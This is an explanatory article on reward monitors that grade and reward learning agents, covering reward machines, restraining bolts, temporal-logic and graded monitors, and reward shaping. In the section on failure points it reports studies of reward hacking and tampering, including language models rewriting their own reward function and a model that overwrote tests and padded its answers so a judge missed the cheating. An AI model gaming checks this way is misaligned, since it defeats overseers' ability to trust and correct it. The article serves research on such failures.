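# Runtime monitors that observe and reward learned agents

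## What a reward monitor is and where the idea comes from

A reward monitor is a program that runs beside a learning agent, records what the agent does, and checks the record using a rule or a classifier. It then outputs a number that the agent learns from, positive for good behaviour and negative for bad. Engineers have built reward monitors out of logical rules for robots, simulated cars and game-playing programs. When a language model is being trained, the monitor is usually a second model that grades the text, or a classifier that reads the first model's internal activations. The idea combines reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, with runtime verification, in which one program checks another while the other is running.

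A household robot might be learning to carry a mug from the living room to the kitchen sink. Its owner wants it to stay out of the bedroom, where a baby sleeps. A monitor on the robot's computer records which room the robot is in and which object it touches at each step. The monitor gives the robot 1 point when an entry shows the mug in the sink, and deducts points when an entry shows the robot in the bedroom. The robot can still enter the bedroom, and the penalty matters only because the robot's learning algorithm shifts its behaviour towards whatever has earned more points.

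### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which learns and acts, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent observes a state (for a robot, this could be the room it is in and what its gripper holds) and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy, which assigns a probability to each action available in each state.

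Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the state. According to the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. This condition becomes a problem when a monitor bases rewards on the agent's history. If the robot earns its point only when it has kept out of the bedroom all along, then "in the kitchen, holding the mug" is no longer a complete state, because it omits whether the robot has been in the bedroom.

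What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over time. In the common discounted form,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot needs five steps to reach the sink by the corridor and three by a short cut through the bedroom, and γ is 0.9. Without a fine, the corridor is worth 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and the short cut 0.9², or 0.81, so a robot that learns well goes through the bedroom. A fine of 1 on the second step pulls the short cut down to −0.09, and the corridor wins. A fine of 0.1 leaves the short cut at 0.72, and the robot goes on waking the baby. Any fine below about 0.17 fails in the same way, even if the monitor catches every visit.

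Sutton and Barto's textbook gives two pieces of advice that apply to monitors. The first is to compute reward outside the agent, because reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a convention of the model, and a robot with access to its own computer might be able to break it. The second is to reward only the goal and never the steps towards it, because a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Designers of reward monitors often do reward steps, and MoVEMo, described below, shows why.

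### Checking one run at a time

Runtime verification comes from software engineering. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the discipline that deals with techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. The run produces a trace, which is a recorded sequence of the system's states or actions. The specification is a written rule that defines which traces are acceptable. A monitor checks the trace against the specification and outputs a verdict.

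Runtime verification grew out of model checking, an older automatic method that takes a model of the system and checks that every execution the model allows produces an acceptable trace. A monitor checks only the trace of the run it observes, which often takes much less computation. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues point out in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that the monitor therefore gives precise information about that run and none about the others. For example, a month of acceptable traces from the household robot doesn't prove that the next day's trace will be acceptable.

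A monitor needs no model of the system it observes. This suits learned policies, since nobody has an exact model of a neural network operating in a real house. Leucker and Schallhart expected runtime verification to become a major technique for adaptive systems, whose behaviour changes over time and is hard to analyse in advance. Bartocci and colleagues describe the practical work as writing the specification, generating a monitor from it and connecting that monitor to the running system. A research community formed around a workshop on runtime verification that began in 2001.

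A useful monitor needs at least three possible verdicts: satisfied, violated and undecided. Under the rule that the robot never enters the bedroom, the verdict is undecided while the robot stays out, because it could still enter later. Once it enters, the rule is permanently violated. The rule that the mug eventually reaches the sink is undecided until the mug gets there, and then it is permanently satisfied. Leucker and Schallhart require a monitor to give a final verdict as soon as every possible continuation of the trace would lead to the same verdict, and not before.

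Runtime verification in its basic form only detects violations, and the observed program typically carries on as before. A reward monitor does not change the current action either, but its penalty changes the agent's policy and therefore its later actions.

### How the two fields met

In *MoVEMo*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues (2018) combined the two fields because they worried about badly designed rewards. They describe a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt and might learn to disable its vision, and another that earns points for cleaning up and might learn to make a mess first. A more detailed reward function that includes more of the designer's knowledge can prevent such behavior and speed up learning, but mistakes in it are also easier to miss. They therefore treated the reward function as software that itself needs verification.

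In their method, the designer draws each goal as a state machine in UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, and writes requirements for the rewards. UPPAAL checks every input the model allows and produces a counterexample when a requirement fails. When all requirements hold, an automatic translation turns the state machines into a monitor for LARVA, a tool that generates monitors in Java. This monitor runs in parallel with the agent, records which states the agent visits, and issues a reward for each.

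Mallozzi and colleagues tried this on a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The car had to stay in the middle of the lane, hold 100 km/h on straight road, and avoid damage, getting stuck and other vehicles. The reward model had 6 automata with 21 states in total. One requirement was that the speed reward be negative whenever the car was more than 10 km/h below its target speed on a straight. On an empty track, the agent took an average of 2.1 hours and 146 episodes to learn to complete 20 laps, compared with 3.4 hours and 303 episodes with an existing hand-written reward formula. It spent 84% of its time in the centre of the road, compared with 61% under the old formula. With opponents on the track, learning was only slightly faster (12.0 hours compared with 13.1), and the car was stuck 37% of the time, compared with 30% under the old formula.

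This is weak evidence for monitoring itself, because the two agents learned from different reward functions and the comparison cannot separate the benefit of the monitor from the benefit of a richer reward. The verification was also limited. UPPAAL checked the reward model, over signals that the designers had divided into discrete steps, but did not check the driving. One requirement, as printed, applies only where the speed error is below 10 and the shortfall from the target speed is above 10. If both terms measure the same gap, no state meets both conditions and the requirement holds trivially. This may be only a misprint, but a passing result from a model checker would not reveal a mistake of this kind. Mallozzi and colleagues left to future work a monitor that prevents dangerous actions instead of penalizing them.

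In the same year, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the reward machine in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. A reward machine is a finite-state machine whose transitions follow labelled events and determine the reward. They designed it to help agents learn, not to supervise them. They reasoned that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent might as well see its structure, which it could use to learn faster. Their simulated office agent earns 1 point for delivering coffee without stepping on any decorations.

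Both designs take for granted that one party builds the agent and the reward together. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, dropped that assumption. They took the name from the Star Wars films, in which owners fit droids with a device that restricts what they do. In the technical version, an authority that need not know how the agent works inside attaches a "bolt" with its own sensors and its own specification. The agent keeps its original task and rewards. At each step it receives

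R = R_agent + the sum of rᵢ over every rule i that the trace so far satisfies,

where rᵢ is the bonus that the authority has set for rule i. The authority needs to know only the rough size of the agent's original rewards, so that its own are neither negligible nor overwhelming.

The leading example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot can locate the items and the guests, but it cannot detect anyone's age and has no memory of who has received what. The bolt has both kinds of information, and its specification requires one drink and one snack for every guest and no alcohol for minors. The robot could not learn this from bonuses alone, because the same delivery to the same table would sometimes earn a bonus and sometimes not, depending on a history outside the robot's state. This would violate the Markov condition, so the bolt also sends the robot its progress on each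 rule. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), a short account of the method, describes how this takes one extra variable in the robot's state, while only the bolt has access to the facts about age and identity. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the problem then reduces to an ordinary MDP, so standard learning algorithms apply unchanged.

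In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned a policy that met the specification in about a minute. The guests sat at tables in known, fixed positions, which probably helped a good deal, because a robot that cannot detect age can still learn which seat must not get beer. It is less clear how the robot would cope with guests who walk around. A test in the video game Breakout showed the advantage of keeping the bolt separate from the agent. One bolt, which required bricks to be removed from left to right, trained both an agent that could only move its paddle and one that could also shoot.

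De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may violate the specification during training. They do not guarantee compliance afterwards either, because the authority can write rules that the agent has no means of obeying.

The two fields have since moved closer. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) used monitors written in an existing runtime verification language directly as reward machines. An earlier system, RMLGym, turned such monitors' verdicts into rewards but did not give the agent the monitor's internal state. Donnelly and colleagues gave their agents that state, much as the restraining bolt does, and the agents learned history-dependent tasks more effectively as a result.

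### From log to learned behaviour

These systems differ in their formal languages and in who controls the monitor, but the signal follows much the same path through all of them, and a fault can occur at any point along it.

| Step | In the household robot | Where a failure can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The monitor records rooms and objects as a trace | The trace omits something that matters |
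| Labels | A labelling function reads facts off each state, such as "the mug is in the sink" | A label is false |
| Verdict | The monitor compares the labels so far with the specification | The specification departs from what the owner wants |
| Reward | The monitor converts the verdict into points | The amount is wrong, or the agent interferes with the computation |
| Learning | The robot's algorithm updates its policy | The policy comes to satisfy the monitor only, or behaves well only while the monitor runs |

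Monitors for language models merge some of these steps. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) use a second language model as a judge, which reads an answer and scores it from 0 to 10. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, and a yes can lead to a penalty for the model being trained. In this setup, the log is the text itself, and one score serves as both label and verdict.

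*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, the number the agent actually receives. Reward hacking is the umbrella term for earning observed reward without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and hides things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. The monitor in such a case may work perfectly, but its rule rewards the wrong thing.

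Reward tampering is a narrower term for cases where the agent influences the process that computes the reward or the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the agent exploits a poor reward function without changing it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to. They did so in fewer than 1% of cases, and the curriculum was so artificial that ordinary training may never resemble it.

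In monitor gaming, an agent learns to score well with a monitor meant to catch bad behaviour while continuing that behaviour. Wong and colleagues, who call this monitor evasion, trained a small language model on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests, and penalised it whenever a judge detected cheating. Most runs still ended in cheating, and 29% of the cheating answers included a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor. These explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss the cheating. The three terms overlap in this example because overwriting the tests already interferes with how the reward is computed, and the added explanation then helps hide that interference from the judge.

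## How a written rule becomes a reward

To reward an agent for obeying a rule, a monitor needs the rule in a form that a program can check at every step. The usual construction starts with a labelling function, which turns each state into a set of facts, and a temporal logic formula that expresses the rule in terms of those facts. An automaton then tracks the trace's progress toward satisfying the formula, and the designer attaches rewards to the automaton's states.

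The example here is a simple robot that carries things on an open tray and moves between three places in a row: a table, a corridor and a sink. When it stops at the table, somebody puts a dirty mug on the tray. The owner wants the robot to visit the table and then the sink. The robot's sensors report where it is, but not whether the tray is loaded.

### From labels to an automaton

The labelling function L takes a state and returns the labels that are true in it. The robot needs two labels, a for "at the table" and b for "at the sink". L returns {a} at the table, {b} at the sink and the empty set in the corridor. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues also let the function read the previous state and the last action, which makes it easier to label changes such as movement. The automaton receives only labels, so a fact without a label can't affect the reward.

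The formula is usually in LTLf, which stands for linear temporal logic on finite traces. It adds operators about time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬):

- X φ means that φ is true at the next step.
- F φ means that φ is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G φ means that φ is true now and at every later step ("always").
- φ U ψ means that ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before it ("until").

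In examples from a game modelled on Minecraft, Camacho and colleagues translate "always avoid zombies" as G ¬near_zombie and "if it is night, stay in the shelter" as G(is_night → at_shelter). The traces are finite because training episodes end, and this changes the meaning of some formulas. "Always eventually φ" and "eventually always φ" both reduce to "φ is true at the last step". Rules about endless behaviour therefore lose their original meaning, which cannot be checked on a finite log.

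Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, illustrate their monitors with the formula

¬a U (a ∧ F b)

or "avoid a until a happens, then eventually reach b". For the tray robot this means going to the table and afterwards to the sink. The first half adds nothing, because any robot has avoided the table until its first visit there. The shorter formula F(a ∧ F b) is true of exactly the same traces. The redundancy is harmless here, but it causes trouble in graded monitors, described below.

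An automatic translation turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another as it reads labels. This formula needs three states:

- State 0: the robot has not yet been to the table. The automaton stays here until it reads a.
- State 1: the robot has been to the table but not, since then, to the sink. The automaton stays here until it reads b.
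- State 2: the robot has done both in order. This is the accepting state, and the automaton never leaves it.

Finally, the designer chooses a weight, say 1. The monitor outputs 1 whenever the automaton is in the accepting state and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot starts at the sink and makes a round trip.

| Step | Place | Labels | Monitor state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sink | b | 0 | 0 |
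| 2 | Corridor | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Table | a | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Corridor | none | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Sink | b | 2 | 1 |

If the episode continued, the monitor would give a reward of 1 at every later step, wherever the robot went. A designer who wants to give the reward only once can end the episode at step 5 or attach the reward to the transition from state 1 to state 2. Computer scientists call a machine with outputs on its states a Moore machine, and one with outputs on its transitions a Mealy machine. The reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues are Mealy machines that can output a whole reward function for each transition, although most of their examples need only a single number.

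The translation can produce a machine far larger than the formula. In *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues describe a rule under which an agent performs sequences of n actions and, on a command, has to repeat one of its earlier sequences. The formula's length grows only with n². But with two possible actions there are 2ⁿ sequences, and the machine has to record which of them have occurred, so it needs on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is 256 for n = 3 and over four billion for n = 5. Few practical rules cause this much growth, and Camacho and colleagues report that the existing translation tools work well in practice.

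### Why the same place earns different rewards

The robot is at the sink at steps 1 and 5, and its sensor readings are the same both times, but it earns a reward of 0 at step 1 and 1 at step 5. The reward depends on the history, so the Markov condition fails.

This affects what the robot can learn as well as how fast. In the corridor, the robot should turn towards the table if its tray is empty and towards the sink if the tray is loaded. A policy that depends only on the robot's location must treat both cases alike. If it always turns the same way, the robot can never visit the table and then the sink. The best such policy chooses between the two directions with equal probability. Starting from the sink, the robot then needs eight moves on average to complete the task, compared with four for a robot that remembers where it has been.

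The three monitor states contain exactly the missing memory. If the robot receives the monitor state u along with its own state s, it can learn "in the corridor with u = 0, go to the table" and "in the corridor with u = 1, go to the sink". The pair (s, u) is the state of a larger decision process called the product MDP:

- Its states are all pairs (s, u), where s is a state of the environment and u a state of the monitor.
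- Its actions and discount factor are those of the original MDP.
- The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a is p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise. Here δ is the monitor's transition function, so the environment moves by chance as before, and the monitor follows it deterministically.
- The reward is whatever the monitor outputs on moving from u to u′.

This gives the tray robot nine pairs, seven of which can occur. The next pair and the reward now depend only on the current pair and the action, so the Markov condition holds again. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected reward in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached. The monitor runs beside the environment and the program adds u to what the agent observes, so nobody has to construct the product explicitly.

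A known reward machine can also speed up learning. In the algorithm of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent keeps a separate table of action values for each monitor state. After each move, the algorithm uses the machine to calculate what that move would have earned in every monitor state and updates all the tables. When the robot walks from the corridor to the sink with an empty tray, it also learns what the same walk is worth with a loaded one. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy if the tables cover every state and the agent keeps trying every action.

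With several rules, the simplest method is to run one automaton per rule and put all their states into the product, which can become very large. De Giacomo and colleagues instead merge the automata into a single machine that outputs the total reward, then reduce it to the smallest equivalent machine. In their most extreme example, rule i gives a reward of 1 if label i is the only true label at step i. For n such rules, separate automata add on the order of n! states, which is more than three million for ten rules. The merged machine only counts steps, so it needs about n states. But it no longer records which rule earned the reward, which could matter to an engineer trying to find out why an agent behaved as it did.

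### When the agent cannot observe the monitor state

*RMLGym* (Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) presents the tool that rewards an agent according to a monitor's verdicts but hides the monitor's state from the agent. Designers write the monitor's rules in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which describes sequences of events.

Unniyankal and colleagues tested their monitor on a pendulum that the agent has to swing up and hold upright. The rule required the angle to be within 0.5 radians of vertical, and the monitor gave a reward of 1 when it was and −1 otherwise. The agent reached an average return of about 130 before 250,000 steps, while an agent trained on the environment's own reward took about 300,000. Hiding the monitor state did no harm because this rule depends only on the current angle. They left history-dependent problems to future work.

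Donnelly and colleagues then tested agents on such a problem. The agent moves on a grid of letters. It has to step on A, which displays a number, then on B, then on C, and then on D as many times as the number indicates. Stepping on a letter out of order fails the attempt. An agent next to C should step on C only if it has already visited A and B, but an RMLGym agent cannot tell whether it has. With the number fixed at 1, the RMLGym agent failed to learn the task reliably in 1,000 episodes, even though the researchers had tuned its settings for this task. Agents that received the monitor state learned it.

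Donnelly and colleagues had also added bonuses for progress, which might have explained the difference, so they trained more agents with the monitor state but no bonuses. These agents also learned the task, and they reached a 100% success rate slightly earlier than the agents with bonuses. The visible monitor state is therefore the more likely explanation, though the RMLGym agents also used a different learning rate and exploration schedule.

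Ordinary reward machines also can't count without bound. A machine with finitely many states can check "three As and then three Bs", but not "as many Bs as As" for every number. RML can, because its rules can store values in variables. In a second experiment, the number at A ranged from 1 to 10. Counting machines that the researchers had written for numbers up to 3 failed on anything higher, while the RML version learned all ten. However, a monitor with variables can have infinitely many states, in which case the usual proof that tabular learning converges no longer applies.

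### Four verdicts and what each one pays

The Boolean monitor above rewards the agent only when the trace currently satisfies the formula. Runtime verification offers finer verdicts. The "undecided" verdict of the previous section covers both a trace that satisfies the rule so far but might still break it and a trace that doesn't satisfy the rule yet but still might. Separating these two cases gives four verdicts in total. De Giacomo and colleagues define a monitoring reward as a formula with four numbers, one for each verdict.

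| Verdict | Trace so far | Possible continuations | Cliff Walking, De Giacomo and colleagues | Sample settings, Unniyankal and colleagues | Letter task, Donnelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporarily true | Satisfies the rule | Some break it | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Temporarily false | Does not satisfy it | Some satisfy it | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanently true | Satisfies it | All satisfy it | 1 | 1 | Did not occur |
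| Permanently false | Does not satisfy it | None satisfies it | −100 | −1 | −40 |

Cliff Walking is a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. The formula ¬cliff U goal says that the agent must avoid the cliff until it reaches the goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step on the way, gains 1 at the goal and loses 100 if it falls. Assigning these rewards requires no extra monitor states, because each state of the automaton already corresponds to exactly one verdict.

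De Giacomo and colleagues prove that once a formula is permanently true or false, it stays so however the episode continues, and the monitor repeats the same reward until the episode ends. If episodes have a fixed length, a program can therefore calculate the rest of that rule's reward as soon as the verdict is permanent.

A designer can easily put a number beside the wrong verdict. In Taxi, another standard exercise, an agent picks up a passenger and drops them off at the right place. De Giacomo and colleagues write the task as F(p ∧ F q), which has the same shape as the tray robot's rule. To penalize illegal pick-ups and drop-offs by 10 points, they add the formula F bad_action and put −10 beside "temporarily true". But F bad_action means "eventually a bad action", which is temporarily false until the first bad action and permanently true from then on. It is never temporarily true, so the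 monitor as printed never applies the penalty. Moving the −10 to "permanently true" would apply it at every step from the first bad action to the end of the episode. To penalize each bad action once, the designer could use F(bad_action ∧ last), where "last" is true only at the final step of the trace so far.

Donnelly and colleagues give a reward of 100 for success, −40 for failure and 0 while the task is unfinished. An agent that explores at random would seldom succeed, so they add 10 points whenever the monitor state changes, and 2 points the first time the agent encounters a new pair of environment state and monitor state. With the same amounts, the tray robot's round trip in the first table would earn 0, 0, 10, 0 and 110, plus 2 for each of the five pairs when the robot first encounters it.

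### Collecting a progress bonus again and again

An agent can repeat a bonus if the monitor can return to an earlier state. The tray robot's automaton only moves forward, so the robot collects at most two bonuses per episode. The letter task's monitor also only moves forward. If each correct letter changes the monitor's state once, an agent that reads the number 10 collects 13 bonuses, or 130 points, which is more than the 100 for finishing. This does no harm, because the agent can collect all 13 only by completing the task.

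Now suppose that the robot loads and unloads its own tray, and that the designer draws a machine with the states "empty", "loaded" and "delivered". Unloading anywhere except the sink sends the machine from "loaded" back to "empty", and every change of state pays 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot at the table that keeps loading and unloading the mug earns

10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100.

A robot that loads the mug, enters the corridor and reaches the sink earns 10 at once and 110 two steps later, for a discounted total of 10 + 0.81 × 110 = 99.1. The loop is worth slightly more than the delivery, and each additional step to the sink widens the gap. Counters create a similar problem without any loop. If a rule counts the agent's steps on A without limit, each further step on A produces a new monitor state and earns both bonuses.

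Researchers met this problem long before reward machines. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, recounts the case of a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. The slides present a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which identifies a kind of bonus that can't have this effect. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and pays the bonus

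F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. Ng and colleagues prove that adding this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Other kinds of bonus carry no such guarantee.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel out over time. Adding them up with the discount factor gives

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

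In the tray example, the designer could set Φ to 10 for "loaded" and 0 for the other two states. Loading now gives a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and unloading gives −10. After discounting, the bonuses from one round of the loop add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The delivery gives 9 for loading, −1 for staying loaded in the corridor and −10 for reaching the end, which also add up to zero after discounting. The two plans therefore differ only by the 100 for the delivery itself. The bonus is still useful, because the robot receives 9 points immediately after loading the mug and doesn't have to reach the sink by luck before it learns anything.

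Donnelly and colleagues describe their bonus as an automated form of reward shaping, the general name for such additions. But their experiments used a discount factor of 0.9, and at that value a flat 10 points per change is not a difference of potentials, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Camacho and colleagues combine reward machines with automated shaping that follows Ng and colleagues, and they report faster learning. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that the potential in this approach depends only on the state of the machine, so the agent receives no guidance on how to get from one machine state to the next.

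Even a reward that correctly favours finishing the task can leave an agent stuck halfway. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) trained agents to balance a pole on a cart while driving first to region A and then to region B. The agents earned 1 point per step before reaching A, 2 per step after reaching it, and 10 per step in B. Some agents stayed in A and earned about 800 points over a 500-step episode, when going on to B could have earned them about 3,000. Moving on risked letting the pole fall, and they had not explored enough to discover the higher reward in B. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on A's side of the track for 300 consecutive steps, starting somewhere between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000 points.

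### Graded monitors

A Boolean monitor pays nothing for coming close. If the rule is that a swinging arm eventually reaches a certain height, an arm that nearly gets there earns as little as one that hangs still. Adalat and Belardinelli therefore use a graded version of LTLf in which every label and every formula has a value between 0 and 1. In their cart-and-pole task, for example, the label "balanced" has the value

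(0.209 − |angle|) / 0.209

with the angle in radians, and 0 if the pole leans further than 0.209. A pole leaning by 0.1 is balanced to degree 0.52. The value of a formula follows from the values of its parts:

- ¬φ is 1 minus the value of φ.
- φ ∧ ψ is the smaller of the two values, and φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- F φ is the highest value that φ has had on the trace so far.
- G φ is the lowest value that φ has had so far.
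- For φ U ψ, the monitor takes, for each step, the smaller of ψ's value there and the lowest value of φ before it. The result is the highest of these numbers.

The monitor stores such running values in memory cells called registers. For F(a ∧ F b), two registers are enough. The first holds the highest value of a so far. At each step, the monitor takes the smaller of that value and the current value of b, and the second register keeps the highest result so far. The reward at each step is the second register's value multiplied by the rule's weight.

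Suppose a now measures closeness to the table and b measures closeness to the sink, with the corridor halfway between them. The two formulas that were equivalent in Boolean logic give different rewards for the same round trip.

| Step | Place | a | b | Reward for ¬a U (a ∧ F b) | Reward for F(a ∧ F b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sink | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Corridor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
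| 3 | Table | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Corridor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Sink | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

F(a ∧ F b) rises to 1 when the robot completes the task. The longer formula never exceeds 0.5, because the robot can't reach the table without first being close to it, and the "avoid a" half now counts this closeness as a partial violation. A robot rewarded by this formula gains nothing by leaving the corridor. Tests that use only Boolean labels would show no difference between the two formulas.

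Another side effect of minimum registers is that their values can't rise during an episode. If the pole leans by 0.1 even once, the value of "always balanced" can't exceed 0.52 for the rest of the episode, however steadily the agent balances afterwards.

Adalat and Belardinelli prove that a graded monitor grows only in proportion to the length of its formula, unlike the enormous automata mentioned above, because it stores the history in registers rather than states. However, their product MDP adds the monitor's states to the agent's and leaves out the registers. In the last table, the robot is in the corridor at steps 2 and 4, and under F(a ∧ F b) a move to the sink gives a reward of 0.5 from step 2 and 1 from step 4. Only the register for a, which holds 0.5 at step 2 and 1 at step 4, distinguishes the two situations. An agent without access to the registers therefore has the same difficulty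 as an RMLGym agent, and Adalat and Belardinelli's proof that a policy without memory is good enough requires the registers to be part of the state.

The monitor identifies a safety rule by its form, which forbids something and never requires anything to happen eventually. Once the agent violates such a rule, the monitor outputs a fixed number ζ, zero or negative, at every remaining step, in place of the rewards from all other rules. Adalat and Belardinelli give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light and should not be able to use later rewards to bring its score back above zero.

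This removes some of the guesswork in setting fines. In the previous section, a fine below about 0.17 failed to stop the household robot from taking a short cut through the baby's bedroom. With ζ = 0, entering the bedroom forfeits the point for reaching the sink, so the robot does better by taking the corridor, and the designer has no fine to tune. But a ζ of zero deters an agent only if it can expect a positive return from obeying the rule. If the robot also lost 1 point per step and had little chance of reaching the sink, it would do better to enter the bedroom, because that would end its losses. The designer should therefore set ζ below any return that the agent could expect from obeying the rule.

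### Twelve environments compared

Adalat and Belardinelli compared three kinds of reward in 12 simulated environments. The rewards came from a Boolean monitor, a graded monitor, and a hand-written reward function, usually the one supplied with the environment. In the six environments with small grids, they trained 500 agents per reward for 2,000 episodes each. In the six with continuous movement, they trained 10 agents per reward for 500,000 or a million steps.

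Returns from different reward functions are not comparable, so each episode's score is a separate measure of task completion, from 0 to 100%, which the agents never received. The reported scores are averages over the whole of training, so a high score can mean that agents learned quickly, performed well by the end, or both. The last column lists what differed between the two monitors besides the kind of logic.

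| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean | Graded | Differences between the monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% | Labels, weights, an extra rule |
| Cartpole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% | Labels |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% | Labels, an extra rule |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% | Labels |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% | None |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3% | 84.4% | 85.0% | None |
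| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% | Several rules |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% | Labels |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% | Labels, several rules |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% | None |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% | Labels, several rules |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% | Labels, one rule |

The graded monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, but the hand-written reward scored highest in nine. The largest gap between the monitors was in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part arm up to a target height. The Boolean monitor rewarded the agent only for reaching that height and subtracted a point per step. The graded monitor rewarded height gained so far, but it also rewarded upward speed under a separate rule and gave the goal a larger weight, so the 90-point gap reflects all three differences. Sparse feedback may not fully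 explain the Boolean monitor's 4.8% either. The standard hand-written reward for Acrobot is also sparse, at −1 per step until the arm reaches the target, and if the experiment used it unchanged, very similar feedback produced 99.1%.

Cartpole, Pendulum and Bipedal Walker are better tests of grading because both monitors used the same rules and weights in those tasks. Grading added 2.4, 27.1 and 7.0 points, respectively. The Pendulum figure probably overstates the benefit. As printed, the Boolean label "upright" requires the cosine of the angle to equal exactly 1, which almost never happens with a continuous angle, so the Boolean monitor had very little to reward. The scoring also favours the graded monitors somewhat. In Mountain Car, where the graded monitor came first, the hidden measure was the agent's closeness to the flag, which the monitor's main rule also rewarded.

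The hand-written rewards had an advantage partly because some of them use facts from inside the simulator, while Adalat and Belardinelli built their graded labels only from what the agent observes. In Bipedal Walker, for example, the agent's observations don't include the robot's position, so no rule over them could directly reward distance covered. A designer could remove this disadvantage by giving the labelling function access to the simulator, much as the restraining bolt uses separate sensors for the party robot.

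In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal tile without stepping into water. The monitors scored about 20 points below the hand-written reward even though their labels identify both kinds of tile exactly, so missing information doesn't explain the gap. The reason may be the weights, which are 100 for "always out of the water", 50 for "eventually at the goal" and −1 per step. By the definitions in the paper, the agent receives the 100 at every step on which it has stayed dry, and in the original version of this environment, reaching the goal ends the episode. An agent next to the goal would earn 149 by stepping onto it, but walking about on dry land would earn 99 per step, worth almost 990 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.9. If the experiments used the printed weights, the monitors rewarded the agent more for staying away from the goal than for reaching it, and more precise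 labels would not have helped.

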